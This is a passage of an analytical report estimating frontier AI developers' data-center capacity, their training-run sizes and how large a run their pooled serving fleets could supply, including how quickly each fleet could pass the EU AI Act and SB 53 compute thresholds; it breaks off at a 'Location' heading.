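| OpenAI | Stargate Abilene | 255,000 | Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 |
| Google | New Albany | 210,000 | Pryor (North) | 637,000 |
| Meta | Temple | 170,000 | Prometheus | 770,000 |

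Abilene is listed for OpenAI because OpenAI is its only user. OpenAI probably also uses Fairwater Atlanta, which Epoch AI thinks it shares with Microsoft. If OpenAI could use all of Fairwater Atlanta for a run, its largest site at the end of 2025 would have been Fairwater Atlanta, with 388,000 H100e, instead of Abilene, with 255,000.

Meta's rank depends heavily on the date. Epoch AI's series puts Prometheus at 92,000 H100e in October 2025 and 410,000 by January 18, 2026. Meta's site is therefore the smallest in the 2025 column, but it would have been the second largest less than three weeks into 2026.

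Google had far more chips in total than at its largest site. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's series included about 940,000 H100e at 11 Google sites, and New Albany, the largest, held less than a quarter of them. New Albany has since grown to 324,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Google New Albany*. Pryor overtook it in September 2026, when a second building opened and raised the site's total from 26,000 to 637,000 H100e. That increase is uncertain because it would require about 1,900 H100e per megawatt in the new building, far more than the older TPU models that Epoch AI lists for the site can provide. The building presumably holds newer chips.

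### Why a run may not be able to use a whole site

A site's size is an upper limit on any cluster inside it, and the cluster may be much smaller, partly because companies open sites in stages. Abilene had one building running in September 2025, two in December, four in May 2026, six in September and probably all eight by November, with about 50,000 GPUs in each. A three-month run that began there in January 2026 could have used at most 255,000 H100e, a quarter of the site's eventual capacity.

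A site can also contain several clusters. In its S-1, SpaceX calls the second 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 a "second cluster". If SpaceX had not connected it to the first by April 2026, the site's 556,000 H100e at that time were two clusters of 278,000 each. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, which leaves less capacity for SpaceXAI's own training runs.

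In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) of SemiAnalysis described Colossus 1 as the largest fully operational single coherent cluster, apart from Google's. Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100e, but Epoch AI's series lists New Carlisle at about 300,000 from June 2025. SemiAnalysis may have estimated fewer chips for New Carlisle, or it may not have counted the site as a single cluster.

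Even sites that companies design for huge training runs do other work. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that Fairwater data centers can join hundreds of thousands of GB200s and GB300s in a single network, but that Microsoft designed them for a mix of workloads. This is because training now includes pre-training (the long first stage on large amounts of text), fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks) and producing synthetic data. The sites also run finished models, according to GeekWire.

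Meta has disclosed more about its clusters than most AI companies. Its first cluster to span several buildings had 129,000 H100s, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's current figure, in H100 equivalents, for Prometheus, Meta's largest site.

### Runs across several campuses

A site's capacity limits the size of a training run only if the run stays within that site. SemiAnalysis made an exception for Google in its comparison because it regards Google as the leader in training across several data centers. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis also ranks groups of linked campuses as single "AI supercomputers", with Google's sites around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, at the top and New Carlisle fourth.

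Counting groups of sites as single clusters would change Google's place in the table. Google's New Albany and Columbus sites together had about 350,000 H100e at the end of 2025, close to the figure for Fairwater Atlanta. Epoch AI lists them separately, and it is not publicly known how much of their combined capacity Google could use for one run.

Microsoft has made the most explicit claim about training across sites. In November 2025, it announced that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* quotes a manager, Alistair Speirs, as saying that "a network of sites" supports a single training job. But Epoch AI's series shows no AI chips running at Fairwater Wisconsin until April 2026, so a frontier-scale run across both sites was probably impossible at the time of the announcement. By mid-June 2026, the two sites together had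 about 1.2 million H100e, slightly more than Colossus 2.

Epoch AI judged in mid-2026 that clusters spanning several campuses were uncommon, and that developers had demonstrated them only at a scale below the frontier. Measured AI reports that Meta plans clusters of millions of GPUs that span several regions.

Such clusters may soon matter more. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run in two years could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents if runs kept growing at the same rate. Of the sites it tracks, Epoch AI expects only QTS Cedar Rapids to be that large by late 2027, and its database does not name a user for that site. A developer without access to it would have to train across several campuses, wait for larger sites or do a smaller run.

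### How large are the actual runs?

Published figures for training runs mostly cover models from 2025 or earlier. The table gives estimates for six well-known models. Most of the estimates come from a list by Epoch AI, which also grades its confidence in each one.

| Model | Developer | Training FLOP | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | SpaceXAI | about 5×10^26 | no grade |
| Grok 3 | SpaceXAI | 4.6×10^26 | high precision |
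| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5×10^26 | speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4×10^25 | low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8×10^25 | high precision |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1×10^25 | low precision |

The grades reflect how much the developers disclosed. Epoch AI calculated Llama's total from the size of the model and its training data, and Grok 3's from the hardware, training time and company statements. It inferred GPT-4.5's total from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested that method on models with known totals, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its total for Claude Opus 4 is largely a guess, with a plausible range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26.

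Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, but comparable estimates do not seem to exist for the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2026. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first known model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If the trend had continued from there, the largest run would have reached about 2×10^27 FLOP by February 2026. Epoch AI also projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Both figures are extrapolations, not records of completed runs.

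The sites could support larger runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month in December 2025. That is nearly 5×10^26 FLOP a month, or about enough to train Grok 4. At the same efficiency, Colossus 2 could have done about 90 GPT-4-scale runs a month in November 2026, or one Grok 4-scale run in about eight days.

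Few developers publish the number of chips in a run, but a run's total compute allows a rough estimate. Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100e from September 2024 until mid-February 2025, when Grok 3 was nearly finished or already out. If all of them had worked on Grok 3, they would have needed to average 30% of their peak 8-bit speed to reach 4.6×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or 18% to reach it in 150 days. Half as many chips would have needed to run twice as fast, so Grok 3 probably used most of the cluster.

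GPT-4.5's training run was much smaller. At the same 18% to 30% of peak speed, its estimated 6.4×10^25 FLOP would take only 14,000 to 23,000 H100e over 90 days. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024, so the run would have used a small part of its fleet even if the true FLOP count was twice the estimate. Meta's 32,000-GPU run likewise used only a third of its cluster.

### How much research computing goes into final runs?

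GPT-4.5 seems typical in this respect. The final run, which produces the released model, takes a minority of a developer's R&D compute budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the final run's share at three companies. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

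| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu took the two Chinese companies' R&D compute spending from their listing documents. They then added up the training FLOP of the models each company released in a period starting and ending one quarter later, because a developer pays for a model's training before releasing it. To convert the FLOP into dollars, they used:

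cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed per GPU × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Denain and Wu assumed prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training. These ranges are wide, and so are the margins of error on the shares. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. That figure is probably too low, because they could not remove the research spending on those models.

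Companies behind the frontier might devote a larger share to final runs, since they can copy methods others have already tested. MiniMax's share fits this theory but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle it.

The shares measure spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because developers keep the chips busy during a big run, while chips used for experiments sit idle between jobs or during debugging.

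Developers have good reasons to spend so much on experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, as saying that labs need to be sure their methods are right before committing to a long, expensive run. It also reports that Grok 4 did not seem much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect this is because SpaceXAI lacked its competitors' improvements in training methods.

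The 10% share also gives a rough idea of the size of OpenAI's runs in 2025. If OpenAI again spent 10% of its R&D compute budget of about $8 billion on final runs, that $800 million would pay for about 470 million H100e-hours at $1.70 each. This is enough to run about 215,000 H100e for three months. OpenAI released several models in 2025, so its largest run probably used fewer chips or took less time.

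## How large a run could a pooled serving fleet supply on paper?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's serving fleet had about 3.4 times the peak speed of its largest site. If OpenAI had pooled those chips for 90 days, they could have supplied about 2.3×10^27 FLOP, more than four times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Google's serving chips for Gemini could have supplied nearly as much. Anthropic's serving fleet was about the same size as its largest site, and SpaceXAI's was about half the size of its largest site.

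These figures assume that every serving chip could join the same training run, whatever its type, location or owner, and that none would be needed to serve users. The real figures are lower, and the next section explains the deductions.

### Serving-to-cluster ratios at the end of 2025

The ratio should compare each firm's serving capacity with its largest training cluster, but outsiders can usually estimate only whole sites, so the table uses each firm's largest site. If that site contains several separate clusters, the true ratio is higher. The serving figures come from the firms' accounts and other financial evidence. Each range is the lowest and highest serving estimates divided by the same site figure.

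| Developer | Serving capacity (H100e) | Largest site (H100e) | Ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini only | 0.79 million | New Albany, 210,000 | 3.8 | 1.6–7.3 |
| OpenAI | 0.87 million | Abilene, 255,000 | 3.4 | 2.0–5.1 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.30 million | Temple, 170,000 | 1.8 | 0.5–4.8 |
| Anthropic | 0.45 million | New Carlisle, 471,000 | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.14 million | Colossus 2, 278,000 | 0.5 | 0.2–1.1 |

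The site figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI expects its capacity estimate for a record-holding site, such as New Carlisle, to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time. For other sites, such as Abilene, the factor is 1.5. Even if the serving estimate were exactly right, a 1.5-fold error would move OpenAI's ratio to 2.3 or 5.1, depending on its direction.

The opening dates matter as much. Epoch AI allows an error of three months either way for record-holders and six months for other sites, and three of the five sites in the table opened or grew in December 2025. Epoch dates Temple's opening to December 9, New Carlisle's growth from 300,000 to 470,000 H100e to December 23, and Abilene's second building to December 24. If the second Abilene building started running in January instead, the largest site that OpenAI had to itself at the end of the year was Project Osmium, a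 Microsoft site with about 150,000 H100e, and OpenAI's ratio was 5.8. If New Carlisle's expansion also started running in January, Anthropic's ratio was 1.5.

If OpenAI could use all of Fairwater Atlanta, which it probably shares with Microsoft, its ratio was 2.2.

Microsoft and Amazon are missing from the table because nobody has published an estimate of their total serving capacity. Fairwater Atlanta had about 11% as many H100e as Microsoft owned, so Microsoft's ratio was above 1 if more than about 11% of its chips served users. The same calculation for Amazon, using New Carlisle, gives a threshold of about 19%. Both companies seem very likely to have passed their thresholds if chips that customers rent for serving count, but many of those chips are already in OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals.

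### Counting the largest site only once

Some of the serving chips may be at the largest site, since Epoch AI notes that developers may both train and deploy models at the sites it tracks. Those chips are in both columns of the table, so the correction leaves them out of the serving fleet:

corrected ratio = (serving capacity − serving chips at the largest site) ÷ capacity of the largest site

This equals the original ratio minus the share of the site that serves users. Nobody has published that share for any of the five sites. The third column below assumes that each site's share is the same as that of the developer's whole fleet, and the last column assumes that the site serves as many users as it can.

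| Developer | Ratio if the site serves nobody | Ratio if it matches the fleet | Ratio if it serves as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini only | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The correction makes little difference to OpenAI and Google, because most of their serving chips must be outside their largest site. OpenAI's serving fleet and Abilene total 1.13 million H100e, or about 1.0 million if half of Abilene serves users.

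For Anthropic, the correction could change the conclusion. New Carlisle is large enough to hold all 450,000 H100e that Anthropic uses for serving. If they were all there, pooling would only reassign chips already at the site, adding no capacity. If New Carlisle did only research and training, pooling would nearly double the capacity available for a run.

### Why the ratios differ so much

The ratio can also be written without any chip counts:

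ratio = serving share of the fleet ÷ largest site's share of the fleet

| Developer | Share of fleet that serves users | Share of fleet at largest site |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini only | 50% | 13% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 15% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 30% | 17% |
| Anthropic | 38% | 40% |
| SpaceXAI | 22% | 44% |

The serving shares differ by a little over a factor of two and the site shares by more than a factor of three, so the ratios differ mostly because some firms concentrate their chips much more than others.

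OpenAI rents from several companies, and its capacity is widely dispersed. Epoch AI lists it as a user of four large sites at the end of 2025: Fairwater Atlanta (about 370,000 H100e), Abilene (250,000), Goodyear in Arizona (210,000) and Project Osmium (150,000). Even if OpenAI had all of Fairwater Atlanta and Goodyear, which it shares with Microsoft, the four sites would hold about 980,000 of its 1.74 million H100e, leaving at least 760,000 elsewhere.

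Anthropic had about 40% of its capacity at New Carlisle, and probably most or all of another 210,000 H100e at an Amazon site in Mississippi. Its filing implies that serving used at most 44% of its capacity in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Applied to its total capacity, those shares give a serving fleet of at most 520,000 or 320,000 H100e, which is 1.1 or 0.7 times the capacity of New Carlisle.

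SpaceXAI kept 87% of its capacity in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which were almost the same size at the end of 2025. If it could have joined the two campuses for a single run, its ratio would have fallen from 0.5 to about 0.25.

Google's and Meta's ratios depend on what counts as serving. The table above counts only Gemini for Google and only the frontier lab's models for Meta. Adding other uses gives much higher figures:

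| What counts as serving | Serving capacity (H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini | 0.79 million | 3.8 |
| Google: also advertising and other internal products | 1.23 million | 5.9 |
| Google: also all chips rented to cloud customers | 2.34 million | 11 |
| Meta: frontier lab's models | 0.30 million | 1.8 |
| Meta: also recommendation systems | 0.88 million | 5.2 |

The 11 is an upper limit, because cloud customers train models on some of the chips they rent. It is also the least useful figure for estimating a pooled run, since Google has promised that capacity to other companies. Meta owns and controls the chips behind its recommendations, so it could use them for a pooled run, though it would lose advertising revenue.

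Meta's figures are also the most sensitive to the date. Measured against the 410,000 H100e that Prometheus had on January 18, 2026, Meta's ratio was 0.7 for the frontier lab alone and 2.1 with recommendation systems included.

### The ratios in late 2026

Epoch AI's estimates of each developer's total capacity stop at the end of 2025, while its site estimates run to November 2026. Updating the ratios therefore means extrapolating the fleets. The table below keeps each developer's serving share the same as before, except for Anthropic's, and uses a different basis for each fleet:

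- OpenAI's capacity grows fourfold a year, in line with Epoch AI's expectation for 2026.
- Google's and Meta's frontier capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's total did in the latest year.
- Anthropic's capacity is what its third-quarter spending would buy if its short-term chips cost as much as the ones Google is renting from SpaceX. Its serving share is a third.
- SpaceXAI's figures are for June 2026, after it had leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

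| Developer | Capacity (H100e) | Serving capacity (H100e) | Largest site (H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.2 million | 3.1 million | Abilene, 1.02 million | 3.0 |
| Google, Gemini only | 3.8 million | 1.9 million | Pryor (North), 0.64 million | 3.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.4 million | 0.7 million | Prometheus, 0.77 million | 0.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.8 million | 0.6 million | New Carlisle, 0.82 million | 0.7 |
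| SpaceXAI | 1.1 million | 0.2 million | Colossus 2, 1.11 million | 0.2 |

All five ratios are lower than at the end of 2025 because the largest sites grew quickly. Abilene quadrupled in 11 months and Colossus 2 in about six. The order of the firms hardly changed.

The capacity figures are the weakest part of these estimates. If OpenAI's fleet grew threefold a year, in line with its spending, its ratio would be 2.3. If its serving share rose to 60% and its fleet grew fourfold, the ratio would be 3.7. Google's and Meta's rows are mostly illustrative, since nothing published shows how either company divided its chips in 2026. SpaceXAI's row is firmer because nearly all of its 1.1 million H100e would fit in Colossus 2, leaving few serving chips elsewhere to add.

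### From chips to a training run

Converting a fleet into the size of a training run takes one formula:

total FLOP = H100e × 0.99×10^15 FLOP a second × utilisation × seconds

The 0.99×10^15 is the H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. Using 35% utilisation, which the evidence below supports, OpenAI's serving fleet works out as follows:

- 870,000 H100e × 0.99×10^15 gives a peak of 8.6×10^20 FLOP a second.
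- At 35% utilisation, the fleet achieves 3.0×10^20 FLOP a second.
- A run of 30 days (2.6 million seconds) reaches 7.8×10^26 FLOP.
- A run of 90 days (7.8 million seconds) reaches 2.3×10^27 FLOP.

Training Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP, which the same fleet could supply in 19 days. It could supply GPT-4's 2.1×10^25 FLOP in about 19 hours, or enough for about 110 GPT-4 runs in 90 days. This agrees with Epoch AI's rough statement that a lab with 1 million H100e could do dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at the same time.

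The 35% comes from the training of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the few frontier runs with good public records. Meta reported that the run used 30.84 million H100-hours, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.8×10^25 FLOP. That works out to 3.4×10^14 FLOP a second for each GPU, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports speeds of 38% to 43% of peak while the job was running. Interruptions and other overheads would explain why the average over all the GPU-hours is a little lower.

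Other evidence is less direct and falls on both sides of 35%. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% when they converted training FLOP into costs. Lee's estimate that Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month implies about 50% of the 16-bit peak. If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 1 for Grok 3, the run averaged between 36% and 60%, depending on how long it took.

Meta's run used about 16,000 GPUs, and OpenAI's serving fleet is more than 50 times as large. Nobody has published the utilisation of a run on anything close to 870,000 H100e. Utilisation would probably be lower than in Meta's run, since failures and slow connections hold up more chips as a run grows.

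The estimate also depends on numerical precision. Most frontier training now seems to use 8-bit numbers for much of its arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed. The table shows how the size of a 90-day run on OpenAI's serving fleet changes with both assumptions.

| Utilisation | FLOP using 16-bit peak speed | FLOP using 8-bit peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.0×10^27 | 2.0×10^27 |
| 35% | 2.3×10^27 | 4.7×10^27 |
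| 50% | 3.3×10^27 | 6.7×10^27 |

The results differ almost sevenfold, but even the smallest is twice Grok 4's total. The two right-hand corners of the table are the least realistic. Runs that use 8-bit numbers still do part of their work in 16 bits, and memory and the links between chips don't get faster, so a run that reaches 35% of the 16-bit peak probably reaches less than 35% of the 8-bit peak. A total near 2×10^27 seems a reasonable central estimate, and 4×10^27 a plausible high one.

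The size of OpenAI's serving fleet is also uncertain. At 35% utilization and 16-bit precision, a fleet of 0.50 million to 1.31 million H100e would supply 1.3×10^27 to 3.5×10^27 FLOP over 90 days. So uncertainty about the fleet's size matters less than uncertainty about how well a job of this size would run.

The next table applies the same formula to all five developers and compares a 90-day run on the serving fleet with one on the largest site alone.

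| Developer | 90 days on the serving fleet | 90 days on the largest site |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.3×10^27 | 6.9×10^26 |
| Google, Gemini only | 2.1×10^27 | 5.7×10^26 |
| Anthropic | 1.2×10^27 | 1.3×10^27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 8.1×10^26 | 4.6×10^26 |
| SpaceXAI | 3.8×10^26 | 7.5×10^26 |

Four of the five developers could have completed a training run at least as large as Grok 4's in 90 days without using any of their serving chips, and Meta could nearly have done so. Pooling would have increased OpenAI's and Google's largest possible runs from slightly larger than Grok 4's to more than four times as large.

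### How quickly could a serving fleet pass the legal thresholds?

Two laws use training FLOP as a threshold for extra oversight. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring additional duties, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier models, applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The table gives the time each serving fleet would need to reach each threshold at 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision.

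| Developer | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 hours | 3.8 days |
| Google, Gemini only | 10 hours | 4.2 days |
| Anthropic | 18 hours | 7.4 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 27 hours | 11 days |
| SpaceXAI | 57 hours | 24 days |

For OpenAI, pessimistic assumptions (500,000 H100e at 15% utilisation) raise the times to 37 hours and 16 days. Optimistic assumptions (1.31 million H100e at 35% of the 8-bit peak) cut them to 3 hours and just over a day.

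A developer needs only a small part of its serving fleet to pass either threshold. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 30 days takes about 11,000 H100e, or 1.3% of OpenAI's serving capacity at the end of 2025. Reaching 10^26 takes about 111,000, or 13%. That is fewer chips than a single building at Abilene holds, so ordinary clusters could already reach both thresholds by then. Pooling matters for runs of 10^27 FLOP and above. A 10^27 run would take OpenAI's largest site about 130 days and its serving fleet about 38.

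### Is the ratio rising or falling?

The ratio rises when a firm's serving capacity grows faster than its largest site. In one year it changes by this factor:

change in ratio = growth of total capacity × change in serving share ÷ growth of the largest site

The record size for a single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's total capacity has grown about fourfold a year. If its serving capacity grew at that rate and its largest site grew as fast as the record, the ratio of the two would rise by about 20% a year. The world's total capacity roughly tripled in 2025, and at that rate a typical firm's ratio would fall by about 10% a year. At the latest world growth rate, 2.6-fold a year, it would fall by about 20%.

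These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the site trend, which ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold growth a year in Epoch AI's simulations. With OpenAI's capacity growing fourfold a year, the ratio could be doing anything between rising by 74% a year and falling by 22%.

Electrical power provides a check that doesn't require converting chips to H100e. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. OpenAI's total power grew about threefold a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. On this measure, too, its fleet grew faster than the largest sites, and the ratio between them rose by about a third a year.

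Individual firms' sites didn't follow the trend closely in 2025. The table compares the growth of each developer's capacity, using Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024, with the growth of its largest known site.

| Developer | Capacity, end of 2024 (H100e) | Growth of capacity in 2025 | Growth of largest site in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 4.5-fold | 4.4-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 3.8-fold | 2.6-fold |
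| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 4.0-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 5.7-fold | no comparable site in 2024 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 3.1-fold | 1.7-fold |

Fleets grew faster than the largest sites at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, but this reversed at Meta within weeks, when Prometheus expanded in January 2026. The 2024 capacity estimates are also rough, particularly for Google DeepMind (214,000 to 775,000 H100e) and Meta (124,000 to 480,000 H100e).

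OpenAI's ratio rose from about 1.9 to 3.4 over the same year, but for a different reason. Its fleet and its largest site grew at almost the same rate, while its serving share rose from a little under 30% to about 50%. That change alone would have raised the ratio by about three-quarters. It can't happen again on the same scale, because a 50% share can at most double and OpenAI needs chips for research. The starting ratio of 1.9 is also uncertain. It compares 110,000 serving H100e with 58,000 at Goodyear in January 2025, but Project Osmium had 150,000 by March. If Osmium was already running at the end of 2024, the starting ratio was only about 0.7.

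The record for the largest site will probably not be broken until the second half of 2027, but OpenAI's fleet should keep growing before then. OpenAI has reportedly forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, which Epoch AI illustrates with 12 gigawatts at the end of that year. At the 2025 average of 920 H100e per megawatt, 12 gigawatts would be 11 million H100e. If half of them served users and Abilene was still OpenAI's largest site, the serving fleet would have about 5.4 times Abilene's computing power. Newer chips would raise that ratio.

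A larger site would bring the ratio back down. Epoch AI's June 2026 projections put Stargate UAE, a campus for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates, at 2.0 million H100e in January 2028, and Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin may pass Abilene in size before then. With 2.0 million H100e at its largest site, OpenAI's ratio would be about 2.7, lower than at the end of 2025.

In the longer run, the world's supply of chips limits how far the leading developers' fleets can outgrow everyone else's. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their fleets could grow only about as fast as the total, and the ratio of a company's fleet to its largest training cluster would depend on whether it put new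 chips into a few very large sites or many smaller ones.

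## How much of a serving fleet could work on one run?

OpenAI's serving fleet had a peak speed of about 870,000 H100e at the end of 2025, but probably only 130,000 to 255,000 of that was at a single site, where the chips could join one coherent run. Chips at other sites could still help by generating training data. Including those chips, between 160,000 and 510,000 H100e of serving capacity could have worked on one model, or 18% to 59% of the fleet's peak speed. OpenAI would have had to take all of these chips away from its users, and the next section covers how many it could spare.

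These totals are the nominal figure minus deductions for chip type, who controls the chips and where they are, plus an allowance for training work that does not need a single cluster. Few of the inputs are measured directly.

### Chip type

Developers keep their chips for years, so a fleet mixes generations. Epoch AI notes that SemiAnalysis describes five-year rental contracts as typical. OpenAI had an estimated 1.48 Hopper GPUs for every Blackwell at the end of 2025. If a Blackwell is 2.53 times as fast as a Hopper, Blackwells supplied about 63% of OpenAI's computing speed (2.53 ÷ (1.48 + 2.53)).

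This mix is inferred from Nvidia's sales, and it would include fewer Blackwells if chips took longer to install after they were sold. The table gives the same kind of breakdown for the other developers. Google's and Meta's rows cover all the chips the parent company owned, and SpaceXAI's covers its two Colossus campuses.

| Developer | Largest chip family | Share of H100e | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
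| OpenAI | Nvidia Blackwell | 63% | Nvidia Hopper |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia Blackwell | 64% | Nvidia Hopper |
| Meta | Nvidia, several generations | 80% | AMD |
| Google | TPU, several generations | 75% | Nvidia |
| Anthropic | Amazon Trainium2 | 46% | Nvidia and TPU, in unknown proportions |

Anthropic's 46% follows from the estimate that Trainium2 chips use 52% of the company's electrical power. Its fleet has since become more varied. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips at Colossus 1, and its Lake Mariner site grew from 59,000 to 293,000 H100e at the end of October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. The site uses about 126,000 of Google's seventh-generation TPUs.

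These shares describe whole fleets, and the mix of chips used for serving could be quite different. OpenAI had about 640,000 H100e of Hoppers and 1.1 million of Blackwells. If every Hopper served users, only 230,000 H100e of the serving fleet would be Blackwells. If OpenAI served users with Blackwells alone, they would make up all 870,000. Blackwells do much more agent work per H100e, which favors using them for serving, but they also fill the newest and largest sites, which suit training best. The 63% is an assumption between these two extremes.

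Mixing two Nvidia generations in one run is possible in principle, but the gain depends on how the operator divides the work. OpenAI's 870,000 H100e would be about 217,000 Blackwells and 321,000 Hoppers. If every chip received the same amount of work, the Blackwells would finish each step early and wait for the Hoppers. Each Blackwell would contribute only as much as a Hopper, so the 538,000 chips would provide 538,000 H100e. The Blackwells alone would provide 549,000, so adding the Hoppers would slightly slow the run. The full 870,000 would be available only if the operator gave each chip work in proportion to its speed. The low estimate for OpenAI therefore includes only the Blackwells, and the high estimate includes all the chips.

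Combining chips from different makers is harder, because Trainiums, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs run different software and connect to each other in different ways. Anthropic could therefore realistically use only the largest group of one kind of chip in its serving fleet for a single run. If that fleet had the same mix of chips as the company's total, the largest group would be about 205,000 H100e of Trainium2. The true amount of Trainium2 could be anywhere from zero to the entire serving fleet, because Anthropic had enough Trainium2 chips to serve all its users, and enough other chips to do so without them.

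Some chips are sold only for running finished models, and a training run could not use them. For OpenAI in 2025, the deduction for such chips is probably close to zero, because almost all of its chips were probably Nvidia's, and developers train models on the same Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that serve users. Nvidia's sales at the time were also mostly of general-purpose chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported that the B300, the GPU inside the GB300, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100's share had fallen below 10%.

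There is no good figure for the share of 2026 chip purchases that are inference-only. That share matters more for OpenAI now that it has begun to buy from several makers. If a tenth of a serving fleet were inference-only chips, the fleet's on-paper capacity for a training run would fall by a tenth, but a run at a site with none of those chips would be unaffected.

### Control

A developer can pool only the chips whose work it controls, whether or not it owns them. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*, Oracle will own the hardware at most of the US sites in Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program, and SoftBank will own it at two, but the chips at every site will run OpenAI's workloads. OpenAI can presumably move the chips it rents at Abilene between serving and training as it likes.

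OpenAI does not control the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI's latest high estimate for these chips is 430,000 H100e, a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. In an essay from May, however, Epoch treated a quarter as the likely figure and half as the upper bound. Half would be 870,000 H100e, as many as OpenAI uses to serve its own customers. Amazon now hosts OpenAI's models too, so more of the chips that run them are outside OpenAI's control.

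The 870,000 H100e already leaves out these hosted services, so OpenAI's figure needs no deduction here.

Anthropic's figure has to be reduced because it includes the chips that cloud partners use to sell Claude, roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute, or about 120,000 H100e. Taking them out reduces Anthropic's serving capacity from 450,000 to about 330,000. The May essay had estimated that partner-run capacity added about 25% to Anthropic's own, which would leave only about 210,000. The 10% is better supported, but it describes 2025. OpenAI has claimed that, under its own accounting rules, Anthropic would have reported about $8 billion less than its $30 billion annualized revenue in early 2026. Epoch AI infers from this that partners brought in somewhat more than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI is a competitor, but if its claim is right, the partners' share of the chips may also have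 grown.

Capacity that a cloud company has sold to others is also unavailable for its own models, but the figures for the end of 2025 need no further reduction for this. Google's 790,000 H100e for Gemini already excludes chips rented to outside customers. It does include Gemini for businesses, which Google sells through its cloud division but runs itself. SpaceX did not lease Colossus 1 to Anthropic until 2026.

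Shared sites are harder to judge. OpenAI probably uses Microsoft's site at Goodyear, Arizona, which has about 205,000 H100e in a mix of H100s and Blackwells. But Microsoft indicated in May 2026 that it had trained one of its own models, MAI-Thinking-1, there, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*. An OpenAI run that used all of Goodyear would therefore require Microsoft to give up its share. The same is probably true of Fairwater Atlanta, where OpenAI is one of the biggest customers but not the only one, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

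### Location

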